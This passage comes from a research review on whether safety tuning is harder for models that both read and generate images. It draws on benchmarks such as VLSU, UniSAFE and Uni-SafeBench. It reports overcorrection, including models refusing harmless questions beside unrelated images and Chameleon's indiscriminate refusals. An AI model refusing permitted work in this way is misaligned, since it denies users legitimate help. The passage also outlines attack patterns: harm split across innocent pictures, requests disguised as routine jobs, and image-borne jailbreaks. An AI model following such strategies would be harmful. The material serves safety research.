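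The requirements are firmer for language models. New contracts must include the two principles, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules and give staff a way to report violations. Vendors must supply a usage policy, a model or system card, user guides and a channel for complaints. An agency can also ask for system prompts, details of filters and the results of bias tests. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract and, under the order, be charged for removing the system. The Department of Energy (2026) passed on these requirements in an acquisition letter in May.

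In practice the guidance relies mainly on disclosure. It does not ban any particular model, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. Hickok (2026), writing for Lawfare, criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies need to change only as far as practicable. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

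## The argument that added modalities make tuning harder

A modality is a kind of data that a model takes in or produces, such as text or images. On 22 February 2024, the day Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people, Nathan Lambert of the newsletter Interconnects suggested in *Google ships it* (Lambert, 2024) that the number of modalities was to blame. He wrote that "multimodal RLHF and safety fine-tuning is much harder than a single modality" and expected the controversy to pass.

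Lambert attributes the claim to "talking with many researchers on the ground" but names none of them and cites no experiment. Most of the free part of the post is about Gemma, a family of language models that Google had released the day before, and the fuller discussion of Gemini is behind a paywall. People who tune models inside companies know things they cannot publish, so their opinion deserves some weight, but outsiders cannot check what they were comparing.

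The Gemini case gives this argument little support. Lambert likened it to DALL·E 2, where OpenAI had also corrected bias too strongly, but OpenAI did so by adding words to prompts, which involves no training on images. If Google did something similar, as the evidence suggests, the fault lay in text that Gemini wrote for a separate image generator. A badly specified goal would explain the pictures equally well. A language model told to vary the people in every story could make the same mistake about Vikings, though readers might take longer to notice. Raghavan says Google also tuned the feature to avoid violent and sexual pictures and depictions of real people. Pursuing all these goals at once may have been difficult, but text-only chatbots have competing goals too.

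A year later, Lambert (2025), in *GPT-4o's images and lessons from native input-output multimodality*, called a single model for text and images "far easier from a behavior perspective" than a language model that rewrites prompts for a separate generator. With two models, it was hard to find out why a picture contained, for example, an elephant that the user had asked to leave out. But Lambert also expected single models to need more data, more skill in mixing it and more stable training.

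### Three meanings of "harder"

Lambert's two posts are compatible if "harder" means different things in them. It could mean that tuning needs more data, computation or engineering, that the same effort produces a less safe model, or that the model more often refuses or spoils harmless requests. These problems need not occur together. For example, a filter that blocks every picture showing skin is easy to build and prevents a lot of harm, but it also blocks many harmless pictures.

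The claim also needs to specify what tuning with added modalities is harder than. Weak reward models, for example, would also be a problem for a generator that only makes images, so they are a reason to think images are harder than text, but they don't show that combining the two is harder than handling either alone. Much of the safety evidence comes from models that read images and reply in text, so it applies to image generation only indirectly.

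### Harmless parts that combine into harm

A photograph of a rooftop and a remark about wondering what falling feels like are each harmless, but together they suggest that someone may be suicidal. If such combinations are especially hard, models should misjudge the pair even when they judge each part correctly. Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VLSU* with 8,187 pairs of real photographs and written queries. Annotators labelled the photograph, the query and the pair separately as safe, borderline or unsafe. Models were about 90 per cent accurate when all three were unsafe, but only 20 to 55 per cent accurate when the parts were safe and the pair was unsafe.

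In 34 per cent of the errors on pairs, the model had judged both the picture and the text correctly on their own. The rest involved a mistake about at least one of them, so the difficulty of combining the two explains only some of the failures.

Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, found a similar weakness with sets of pictures, most of them made by image generators. One set shows scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down. A user could request these one at a time, and a check on each picture alone would pass them all. OpenAI's moderation tool, given each set pasted into a single image, caught 16 per cent of the harmful sets. GPT-5.4 caught 59 per cent in that format and 76 per cent when given the pictures separately.

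A modest amount of training closed most of the gap. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, caught 45 per cent of the harmful sets. After Lv and colleagues fine-tuned it on 2,294 labelled sets with short explanations, it caught 92 per cent and correctly passed 90 per cent of the harmless ones. The training and test sets came from the same process, so the model may do worse on unfamiliar combinations. Still, much of the original weakness seems to come from missing training data.

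Text can also divide harm among innocent-looking parts, as when someone splits a dangerous question into several harmless ones. Image generation has an advantage because the provider can check the whole picture before anyone sees it, whereas chatbots often display text as they write it. That check does not help if the harm emerges only over a series of pictures or after the user adds a caption.

### Harm that depends on intent and context

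The same textbook picture of chemicals can accompany a question about what the mixtures would create or a question about how to make poison. A system that cannot distinguish these requests can reduce one kind of error only by making more of the other. Palaskar and colleagues found this trade-off in Gemini 1.5. Different instructions cut its refusals of borderline requests from 62.4 to 10.4 per cent, but also cut its refusals of unsafe requests from 90.8 to 53.9 per cent.

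This does not show that images are worse than text, because the experiment had no text-only version of the same requests. Text can be ambiguous too, since a novelist and a poisoner may type the same question. The tradeoff between safety and permissiveness is also avoidable. In the earlier comparison of commercial filters, one was both safer and more permissive than two of its rivals.

The prompt usually gives an image generator some context and may include the picture's purpose, but the user can lie about it, and the picture can circulate without the prompt. Consent is a harder problem for images than for text, since a realistic picture of a colleague can do harm that a written description would not.

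### Weaker judges of images

A generator can exploit a weak reward model, so image generators would be harder to tune if their reward models were less reliable. If images themselves make judging less reliable, the same model should agree with people less often about images than about text. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave models two outputs and a written criterion, and asked which output met the criterion better. With ties excluded, average accuracy was 78.4 per cent for text replies, 64.6 per cent for images generated from prompts and 58.1 per cent for edited images.

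One model scored 12 per cent on edited pictures, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, probably because it often gave no usable answer. Such failures lower the average, but even the strongest judges were about 15 points worse on images. The best scores for the three tasks were 88.3, 73.7 and 73.9 per cent.

Text judges also do badly on difficult cases. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on average on *RewardBench 2*, a newer text benchmark, than on its predecessor. That drop is larger than the 14-point gap between text replies and generated pictures in Jin and colleagues' results, so the choice of test can matter more than the modality.

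Preference judgements may be easier to collect for images. In January 2024, a month before making the claim about Gemini, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that preference data was "much harder" to collect for text, and gave Midjourney's choice of four pictures as an example of collecting it for images. In the same post, he treated the accuracy, diversity and cost of multimodal preference data as an open question. Easier collection lowers the cost of building a reward model, but it doesn't ensure that the model is accurate.

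A second modality can also improve the model that judges images. *MSRL* (2026) reports that more reinforcement learning on text judgements improved a reward model's judgements of images without extra image data. *Learning to Generate via Understanding* (2026) uses a unified model's own ability to interpret images as the reward for generating them, which a model that only generates images could not do. *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* relies on the same ability and reports that the unified model recognised harmful images well on common benchmarks.

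### Probabilities and credit

If the lack of probabilities in diffusion models and the credit assignment problem make image models harder to tune, methods that work for text should fail more often, or need more resources, when developers apply them to images.

Rao and Rachuri (2026), in *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, applied DPO to both image understanding and image generation in Janus-Pro, a unified model. Training on pairs of answers to questions about pictures raised its score by 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 6, but this gain was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For image generation, none of the nine methods they tried improved the match between prompt and picture in the 7-billion-parameter version, and all of them worsened it in the 1-billion-parameter version. When they trained on pictures alone, the loss stayed at 0.691, close to its value before training,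 so Janus-Pro had learned almost nothing about which picture was better.

Janus-Pro is autoregressive and supplies probabilities, so a lack of them cannot explain why it was hard to tune. Rao and Rachuri blame the way it turns pictures into tokens. But they had 1,300 pairs of answers and only 288 pairs of pictures, while Diffusion-DPO used about 850,000 pairs of pictures. In their main experiment, the preferred picture was a real photograph, which the model may have been unable to imitate. Hong and colleagues raised several of Janus-Pro's scores with reinforcement learning, so its tokens do not prevent tuning altogether.

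For diffusion and flow matching, the workarounds described earlier are effective, but they require extra computation and took years of research to develop. This makes image models harder to tune, but it is no reason to expect a less safe model once a developer has done the tuning.

### Balancing text and images in training

Lambert also asked in the January post how to balance text-only data with images, since a model trained on too few images may overfit to text. If this balance is a serious problem, training on both tasks should give worse results than training on each alone.

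Rao and Rachuri found a simple way for this to happen. Janus-Pro uses 576 tokens for a picture and about 30 to 100 for a written answer. The gradient was 11 to 14 times larger for pictures. With equal weights, training on both tasks erased the 0.26-point gain in answering questions. One remedy weights each task by the size of the other's gradient. With $g_U$ for understanding and $g_G$ for generation, the weights are

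$$w_U=\frac{\|g_G\|}{\|g_U\|+\|g_G\|},\qquad w_G=\frac{\|g_U\|}{\|g_U\|+\|g_G\|}$$

If the gradients have sizes 1 and 14, the weights are about 0.93 and 0.07, so both tasks contribute equally. This weighting and two similar schemes produced gains of 0.01 to 0.04 points, too small to distinguish from no change. The reweighting may have prevented damage, but it did not recover the benefit of training on answers alone.

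The two gradients were almost at right angles, so the tasks were not pulling the model's weights in opposite directions. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?*, tested whether such opposition matters by training small models to draw coloured 5-by-5 grids and answer questions about them. Removing more and more of the conflict between the gradients did not improve the balance between the two skills. Weighting the tasks by their number of tokens, which Rao and Rachuri had found as good as the formula above, lowered average drawing accuracy from 99.8 to 60.7 per cent. This method gave the drawing task less weight because it had more tokens, even though its gradient was already the smaller of the two. Grids are far simpler than photographs, but the result suggests that task weights should not be set by token count alone.

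Joint training can also help. *LongCat-Next* (2026) compares a model trained on both understanding and generation with models trained on only one of them. With comparable amounts of data for each task, the joint model's loss was 0.02 lower on generation and differed by only 0.006 on understanding. These figures come from general training on large datasets, but preference tuning may behave differently.

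For reinforcement learning, *PairUni* (2025) describes joint training as highly sensitive to how developers group the data and divide credit between tasks. To address this, it builds examples in which both tasks use the same picture, with a language model writing the missing prompt or question. Both abilities improved. *Emu3.5* (2025) rescaled every reward to a 1–10 scale, then trained on several multimodal tasks at once.

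Reward models need balanced data too. When Jin and colleagues trained one only on preferences about images and video, its accuracy on text fell from 61.4 to 52.3 per cent, with ties included. Training on text as well raised that to 75.3 per cent and barely changed accuracy on generated pictures, which was 58.4 per cent instead of 58.9. Adding the extra modality required more data and some care in mixing it.

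### Losing earlier safety training

Training a language model on images could undo some of its earlier training to refuse harmful requests. On this view, further training should damage safety more when a request includes an image. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on harmful examples from a narrow subject. Its misalignment score was then 70.7 on tests with images and 41.2 on text alone. But they deliberately used harmful data, so the experiment does not show that ordinary image training has this effect. Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken safety in generators that only make images, as described earlier.

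Alternatively, the model may never have learned to recognise harm in images. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave ten vision-language models pictures with a neutral request to list the steps of the activity shown. The models refused 10 to 93 per cent of the time when the picture showed something harmful, and 62 to 100 per cent when it contained harmful written words. In each model, the researchers found 48 to 130 neurons (single computing units) that drove refusals of harmful text. Suppressing these neurons cut refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points. When the researchers ran the same search for images, they found at most nine neurons per model.

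Li, Zhang and colleagues also found that about five directions in a model's internal representation captured text safety, while visual safety needed at least 50. This suggests that the same amount of safety training may achieve less for images. Models trained on images from the start showed the same pattern, so the loss of earlier text training cannot fully explain the difference.

Developers can repair some of this without retraining from scratch. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning only the vision or language component as cost-effective, and covers datasets such as VLGuard that pair images with text. Safety learned from text can also transfer to image generators. Poppi and colleagues steered generators with a safety direction from a language model. FLUX.1-schnell became safer with little loss on harmless prompts, while Z-Image's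 pictures drifted from the prompt more quickly. A more direct test of the claim would compare text and pictures from the same unified model. *UniSAFE* (2026) covers both, including pictures built up over several turns.

### Whether images lead to more overcorrection

Li, Zhang and colleagues also paired harmless questions with unrelated harmful pictures. The ten models refused 0.9 to 6.1 per cent of the questions without a picture and 3.5 to 41.6 per cent with one. In eight of the models, pictures of harmful written words caused more refusals than pictures of harmful scenes. The models may therefore be overreacting to any harmful material near the question, especially words, which would weaken the evidence that images themselves cause overcorrection.

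Some of the difference comes from how a developer balances catching harmful content against wrongly flagging harmless content. In Lv and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 94 per cent of harmful sets of pictures but wrongly flagged a third of the harmless ones. GPT-5.4 caught only 76 per cent of the harmful sets but wrongly flagged just 6 per cent of the harmless ones. A small model that Lv and colleagues trained for the task did well on both measures, so a developer can reduce overcorrection without letting through much more harmful content.

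Image generators can also overcorrect without refusing anything. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tested safety methods on harmless prompts that specify colours, shapes, textures and numbers of objects. After concept erasure with MACE, Stable Diffusion 1.4's colour score fell from 0.37 to 0.18 and its number score from 0.45 to 0.29. The CLIP score fell only from 0.31 to 0.29, so a developer who relied on it could easily miss the damage. Another method, VISU, kept the colour score at 0.39 and the number score at 0.43. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produces only images, so this kind of overcorrection does not depend on combining modalities.

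## Safety measured in models that both read and generate images

If combining text and images makes safety tuning harder, a unified model should be worse at avoiding harmful pictures than harmful text. Training a language model to generate images might also make it less safe. Two benchmark studies from 2026 tested for these effects and found large differences, but neither could control for how much safety training each model had received.

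### Harmful pictures and harmful text

*UniSAFE* has 6,802 test cases in seven tasks. In four of them, the model has to generate an image from a prompt, edit one, combine two, or build one up over four turns. In the other three, it has to respond in text to a written request, a request written in an image, or a question about an image.

The researchers wanted to vary the form of a request while keeping its harmful result the same. They began with a short phrase for the harm, such as "knife attack". The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro placed it in a plausible scene, such as two chefs in a kitchen, and devised several ways to request that scene. A drawing prompt describes the whole scene. An editing request pairs a harmless picture with an instruction that contains no alarming words. A combining request supplies two harmless pictures, one of the setting and one of the object, and the harm appears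 only when the system merges them. A four-turn request starts with a harmless picture and adds one element at a time. The team made 781 scenes, each with four image requests, and 1,226 text targets, each with three text requests.

Three vision-language models judged the outputs. The table gives the percentage of outputs judged harmful, averaged over harm categories, for some of the 15 models tested. A dash means the model does not support the task.

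| Model | Picture from prompt | Edited picture | Two pictures combined | Four turns | Written request | Writing in an image | Question about a picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4 | 29.0 | 34.8 | 31.3 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0 | 51.6 | 43.5 | 53.9 | 36.4 | 26.5 | 36.0 |
| BAGEL | 66.8 | 55.0 | – | 60.2 | 54.5 | 46.1 | 42.0 |
| Show-o2 | 65.8 | – | – | – | 54.1 | 13.2 | 39.9 |
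| OmniGen2 | 55.8 | 44.9 | 26.1 | 17.4 | 44.3 | 32.8 | 34.6 |
| Nexus-Gen | 42.6 | 40.2 | 28.2 | 19.4 | 43.1 | 42.5 | 41.9 |
| BLIP3-o | 61.6 | – | – | – | 47.7 | 47.5 | 44.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (text output only) | – | – | – | – | 48.7 | 47.3 | 43.6 |

Of the models in the table that both read and generate images, GPT-5 has the largest relative gap between the harmfulness of its pictures and its text. It produced harmful pictures in 26.4 to 34.8 per cent of cases and harmful text in 5.5 to 12.7 per cent, so on average its pictures were almost four times as likely to be harmful. Show-o2's gap is larger in percentage points, but its pictures were less than twice as likely to be harmful as its text.

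### What the gap can and cannot tell us

Only the image cases cover copyright and personal likeness, and only the text cases cover cybersecurity, privacy and economic harm. Some kinds of harm may be harder to avoid than others, so the shared scenes support comparisons among the four image tasks, such as drawing and editing, but not between images and written answers.

For Gemini, the two halves of the table also come from different models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for pictures and Gemini 2.5 Pro for text. The researchers used GPT-5 through a single interface, which does not show whether one network produces both text and pictures.

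The commercial systems' refusals make the comparison even harder. GPT-5 mostly declined harmful text requests in its own words, but every refusal of an image request, from GPT-5 or Gemini, was an error message or an empty result from the surrounding system. *UniSAFE* tentatively attributes this to extra filters around image generation. If that is right, comparing GPT-5's text and image results means comparing the model's own refusals with the company's filters, and a weak filter is no evidence of how hard the model behind it was to tune.

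The size of the gap also depends on who judges the outputs. Three people rated a sample from 0 for a refusal to 3 for high risk. Averaged over tasks, their published scores were 1.10 for GPT-5's pictures and 0.76 for its text. The averages were 1.65 and 1.56 for Gemini, and 1.98 for both Qwen's image model and its text model, so people saw a clear gap only in GPT-5. The automatic judges gave Gemini's answers to written requests an average of 1.35, compared with 1.69 from people, but the two were much closer on its pictures. The automatic and human averages had a correlation of 0.96 across models and tasks, but even with a correlation that high, the automatic judges could be scoring one kind of output more leniently.

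Some open models are, on average, no more harmful on image tasks than on text tasks. Nexus-Gen's average harmful rate is 32.6 per cent on image tasks and 42.5 per cent on text tasks, and OmniGen2's rates are 36.1 and 37.2 per cent. The researchers suspect that open models often fail to understand the more complex image requests and produce something harmless by accident. OmniGen2's results fit this explanation because it was more harmful with images than with text when requests were direct (55.8 against 44.3 per cent) and least harmful on the complicated tasks. Nexus-Gen, however, was no more harmful with images even when requests were direct.

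A model can also appear safe because it cannot read text in an image. Show-o, the predecessor of Show-o2, produced no harmful answers when the request appeared as writing in an image, but it didn't refuse any of these requests either, so it probably could not read them. The more capable Show-o2 answered harmfully in 13.2 per cent of those cases. On written requests, the rate of harmful answers rose from 15.5 per cent for Show-o to 54.1 per cent for Show-o2, which the researchers attribute partly to a different starting language model.

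### Safety before and after a language model learns to draw

*Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares unified models with the language models they were built from. Its benchmark, Uni-SafeBench, has 2,939 malicious requests in seven tasks. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B judges each response twice, with and without a summary of what the user was trying to do. The summary matters for a response like "Disconnect the red wire", which looks harmless unless the user is asking about high-voltage equipment. A graphic picture of a wound, however, can break the rules whatever the user intended. A response counts as safe only if it passes both checks, and the judge agreed with people about 94 per cent of the time on each.

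The most informative results come from 630 malicious requests in plain text:

| Model | Language model it started from | Safe responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | – | 98.1 |
| Show-o2 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 89.4 |
| Tar-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66.0 |
| BAGEL | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | – | 96.5 |
| Tar-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 87.6 |
| Harmon | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 79.7 |

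These requests contain no pictures, so trouble with reading images cannot explain the drop, and the language model itself must have changed. The three larger unified models had the same starting point but ended up 38 points apart, so the result depends heavily on how the developers trained them. Larger size did not prevent the loss, since Tar-7B lost more than Tar-1.5B.

The loss looks much smaller in *UniSAFE*, where BAGEL and Show-o2 answered written requests harmfully about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 48.7 per cent for the related Qwen2.5-VL. The prompts probably explain the difference. *UniSAFE* disguises its requests as routine jobs such as translation or summarising, and even Qwen2.5-VL answered nearly half of them harmfully. Peng and colleagues extended a collection of openly harmful instructions, which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always handled safely. BAGEL therefore lost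 mostly its starting model's resistance to openly harmful requests, since that model had little resistance to disguised ones.

BLIP3-o is close to a control because its developers froze Qwen2.5-VL and trained only the image-generating part. In the earlier table, its harmful rates on the three text tasks are within about one percentage point of Qwen2.5-VL's. Adding image output therefore need not make a model's text less safe if the language model's weights stay the same. But BLIP3-o still produced harmful images for 61.6 per cent of direct requests, so whatever Qwen2.5-VL had learned about refusing did not carry over to image generation.

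### How an answer begins

Peng and colleagues looked at the first token of each answer to see what had changed inside the models. A model that puts most of its probability there on words such as "Sorry" will probably refuse.

They measured this on the 630 text requests. Entropy shows how widely a model spreads its probability over possible first tokens:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability, and it grows as more tokens become plausible. The refusal mass is the total probability of tokens that usually begin a refusal. The refusal margin compares the scores of those tokens with those of the alternatives, and a positive margin favours refusing.

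| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Tar-7B | BAGEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.097 | 0.537 | 2.880 |
| Probability of the likeliest first token (%) | 97.1 | 85.7 | 28.7 |
| Refusal mass (%) | 94.2 | 17.3 | 0.002 |
| Refusal margin | +7.5 | −6.4 | −11.9 |

The original model nearly always began with a refusal. Tar-7B's probabilities for how to begin were still fairly concentrated, but usually on something other than a refusal. BAGEL had no dominant opening, and refusal words had almost disappeared from its likely openings.

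This is good evidence that training changed the model's behaviour, but the first token is an imperfect measure of safety. An answer can begin with "Sorry" and go on to give harmless advice, or begin with "Here" and still avoid the harm. BAGEL almost never opened with a refusal word, yet 51.4 per cent of its answers were safe. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct put 94.2 per cent of its probability on refusal words, but the judge labelled only 27.3 per cent of its answers as explicit refusals.

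Peng and colleagues suggest that learning to generate varied content may make refusals less precise. They also noticed that Tar sometimes produced image tokens in response to a text request, so sharing one output between text and images may cause some interference, though they treat this only as a clue. The first-token test cannot separate either effect from the degradation that further training ordinarily causes, which also affects generators that only make images.

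### Requests that nobody refused

The open unified models refused none of Peng and colleagues' requests for unsafe pictures, but many of the pictures they produced were harmless. The share of safe pictures was 63.6 per cent for BAGEL, 66.2 per cent for Janus-Pro and 76.2 per cent for JanusFlow. Some of these pictures were probably safe only because the models lacked the skill to draw what was requested. For example, BAGEL did well on requests that would invade someone's privacy, perhaps because it could not draw a recognisable person.

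Peng and colleagues attribute the missing refusals to how these systems separate drawing from conversation. Once the program starts image generation, the model cannot answer in words. This restriction is a choice about how to run the model, at least for Janus-Pro, which handles text and images as one sequence of tokens. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) describes training Janus-Pro to end its turn after declining an unsafe request and to start an image after a safe request, using only 110 safe and 110 unsafe prompts.

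Some models also responded safely more often to image requests than to text requests. Emu3 responded safely to 70.8 per cent of unsafe image requests and 17.3 per cent of malicious text requests, and JanusFlow to 76.2 and 16.2 per cent. BAGEL and Janus-Pro also did better with images, while Show-o2, Harmon and Tar-1.5B did worse. The text and image prompts came from different collections, so the direction of the gap in any one model may depend mainly on which collection was harder.

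### Was there any safety tuning to lose?

One of the paper's examples of safety lost through unification compares Janus-Pro, at 63.5 per cent safe on malicious text, with DeepSeek-VL-Chat, at 97.8 per cent. DeepSeek-VL-Chat reads images but cannot generate them. It has also had safety tuning, whereas Janus-Pro's developers started from a base language model without it. A fairer comparison is with DeepSeek-VL-Base, the untuned version, which scored 64.8 per cent, reducing the gap from 34 points to about one.

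The other tasks that both models support are less clear-cut:

| Request | DeepSeek-VL-Chat | DeepSeek-VL-Base | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious text alone | 97.8 | 64.8 | 63.5 |
| Harmful picture, harmful question | 80.7 | 68.1 | 63.1 |
| Harmful picture, harmless question | 83.3 | 33.4 | 32.3 |
| Harmless picture, harmful question | 66.7 | 61.0 | 46.0 |
| Both harmless alone, harmful together | 90.8 | 88.5 | 80.3 |

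Janus-Pro was less safe than the untuned model on every row, by 15 points on one of them, so learning to generate images may have made it somewhat less safe. But on the two rows where the chat model leads Janus-Pro by the most, the untuned version of the chat model has almost none of that lead.

The models that started from Qwen2.5, by contrast, began with safety tuning and lost part of it. According to Peng and colleagues, current unified models generally get no further safety training after developers combine the two abilities. This fits the published recipes for commercial image models described earlier, which rarely include a separate safety stage. The drop from 98.1 to 51.4 per cent therefore shows what happened to earlier safety training that was not renewed, but not how BAGEL would have responded to a new round. Peng and colleagues describe the drop as a result of current recipes,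 without attributing it to a single cause.

Chameleon is the only open unified model in Peng and colleagues' comparison that received safety training. *UniSAFE* notes that its developers included safety among the categories for supervised fine-tuning. Chameleon responded safely to 99.8 per cent of malicious text requests and to at least 98.9 per cent in each of the four tasks that combine a picture with a question. But it scored only 24.5 per cent on an ordinary test of understanding pictures, where Janus-Pro scored 66.7, and Peng and colleagues attribute this to indiscriminate refusal. Safety tuning can therefore prevent nearly all harmful text in a unified model, but in this case it came with a great deal of overcorrection. Heavy-handed tuning could do the same to a text-only model. Chameleon's image generation was not available to test, so these results don't show whether its pictures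 would be safe.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image did better on balance. It was safe in 87.2 per cent of cases across all seven tasks, compared with 67.9 per cent for Tar-7B, and it scored 86.5 per cent on the test of understanding pictures. Filters that outsiders cannot switch off may explain much of its safety record. Uni-SafeBench contains no harmless requests that sound dangerous, so its safety scores do not measure how often these systems refuse such requests.

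### Does safety learned from text cover pictures?

Developers would need less new training if a model's safety training on text also applied to images. Two 2024 papers on models that read images and answer in text reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether it does.

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, found that safety training on text did not carry over to pictures. They collected 20,531 pictures of things such as guns, blood and pornography, and had a model caption each one. They then gave vision-language models either the picture or the caption and asked them to describe the harmful content. Qwen-VL-Chat avoided a harmful response to 86.9 per cent of the captions about guns but only 5.7 per cent of the pictures. The language model inside it scored 86.4 per cent on the same captions, so learning to read images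 had left the safety training for text intact.

To find the reason, Xu and colleagues looked for the layers at which words such as "sorry" suddenly become more likely. Hiding the harmful words from the model at those layers weakened its defences more than hiding them elsewhere. At the same layers, the model's internal representation of a picture was too far from that of its caption to trigger the same response. Their remedy uses related text to bring the two representations closer together as the model learns to read images. This improved safety with pictures without any safety training on them.

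The test probably makes the problem look worse than it is. The pictures also included knives, alcohol and cigarettes, and a model failed if it described one of them, although describing a kitchen knife does no harm. The difference between captions and pictures is still striking, because the same standard applied to both.

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, found that training on text alone could be enough. They took LLaVA-1.5, which reads images, and changed only its language model, using a method called unlearning. Training minimises

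$$L=-0.5\,L_{\text{harm}}+L_{\text{refuse}}+L_{\text{KL}}$$

The first term has a minus sign, so training makes harmful answers less likely. The second trains the model to refuse with answers such as "I cannot assist with this". The third is a KL penalty on its answers to ordinary questions. The team compared this method with training on images paired with text. The next table gives the percentage of harmful answers on two sets of attacks that use images.

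| Training | Jailbreak in Pieces | miniJailbreakV | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 37.5 | – |
| Unlearning, text only | 7.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Unlearning, FigStep pictures | 28.5 | 21.0 | 14.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, FigStep pictures | 61.1 | 38.2 | 13.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, JailBreakV pictures | 7.9 | 6.8 | 14.3 |

Text-only unlearning gave the best results in about a sixth of the time. But FigStep is small and contains only harmful requests written inside images, while the text data covered many kinds of harm. When the pictures came from the more varied JailBreakV collection, even plain supervised training did almost as well on the first test. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that coverage of different harms matters more than whether the data include images. After text-only unlearning, a reward model's average score for the model's answers to ordinary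 factual questions fell from 0.49 to 0.31, but the model's accuracy on questions about pictures did not fall.

The two findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Xu and colleagues tested safety training that the language model had received before it could read images. Chakraborty and colleagues applied theirs to a model that could already process both text and images. Their attacks also asked for harmful advice, such as how to smuggle the objects in a picture onto a plane. The model could learn from text to avoid giving such advice, but a description of a gun is a different kind of answer. Safety training may therefore fail to cover a modality added later, even though another round of text training after the addition would cover it.

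Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) show in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* that the weakness persists in newer models and that safety signals from text can reduce it. Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely 98.3 per cent of the time when the text expressed the harm, but 53.3 per cent when only the picture did. They read through 200 failures. In 37 per cent, the model seemed to overlook the danger in the picture. In the other 63 per cent, it responded to the dangerous element without treating it as a safety matter. In one case it recognised a firearm and then gave tips for swapping its parts, a failure that better image recognition would not have prevented.

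Xiao and colleagues compared the model's internal state when it correctly refused harmful text with its state when it missed harm in a picture. Adding a refined version of the difference to the internal state made the model safer with pictures without changing its weights. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) reports a similar transfer in Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL 3.5, using a steering direction found from text alone. But steering at the layers where this worked best on harmful requests could also make the model refuse harmless ones, and stronger steering increased these refusals in two of the three models. Centring the representations separated harmful images from harmless ones more cleanly.

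None of these models draws, and a model could refuse to discuss a violent photograph but still draw one on request.

The closest evidence on image generation comes from the steering method of Poppi and colleagues, described earlier, which adds a language model's safety direction to a generator's representation of the prompt. In one version, a direction from Llama 3.1 cut FLUX.1-schnell's rate of unsafe pictures from 30.7 to 3.8 per cent. A random direction cut it only to 28.1 per cent, so the content of the direction clearly mattered. The evidence from Qwen-Image is weaker, because a random direction cut the rate from 38.4 to 22.2 per cent, though it also damaged the pictures. The Llama directions cut it to between 8.7 and 18.4 per cent, depending on how the team matched the two models. The method transfers safety from text to image output only through the prompt, so it cannot help when the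 prompt is innocent and the harm first appears in the picture. It also involves no safety training of the generator.

### The experiment that is missing

A direct test would give equal safety training to matched models with and without image output. Nobody seems to have published one.

Such a test could start with several copies of one language model. One copy would learn to read images, and a second would learn to both read and generate them, with the same data and computation for reading. Further training on any subject can weaken safety, so a third copy should get an equal amount of extra training on harmless text. The researchers would measure how often each copy gives harmful answers and how often it refuses harmless requests, then apply the same safety tuning to every copy and measure again.

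Comparing only the final scores would repeat the mistake of setting Janus-Pro against a safety-tuned chat model. The quantity of interest is how much the tuning helped. If $T_0$ and $T_1$ are the harmful rates before and after tuning for the copy that only writes, and $U_0$ and $U_1$ are those for the copy that also draws, then the difference in benefit is

$$D=(T_0-T_1)-(U_0-U_1)$$

A positive $D$ would mean that the tuning helped the unified copy less. If tuning cut the harmful rate from 30 to 5 per cent in the first copy and from 50 to 25 per cent in the unified copy, $D$ would be zero because both rates fell by 25 points. But the first copy would have lost five sixths of its harmful answers and the unified copy only half, leaving the unified copy five times as likely to give one. A better measure might be how many training examples each copy needs to reach the same harmful rate without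 refusing more harmless requests. That would also come closest to what developers mean when they call tuning hard.

The copy that outputs only text has no images to compare, so the image half of the test needs a different comparison model, which could be a generator with the same image training that cannot produce text. The researchers would give this generator and the model being tested the same harmful scenes. People should judge at least a sample of the results, because the automatic judges in *UniSAFE* treated text and images so differently.

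"Equal safety training" also needs a definition, because a unified model has more to learn. One option is to give every copy the same written examples first, then add examples of refused image requests to the unified copy until its pictures are as safe as its text. The number of extra examples would measure how much more safety training the added modality requires. That number might be small, or the extra examples might start to undo what the model had learned from text.

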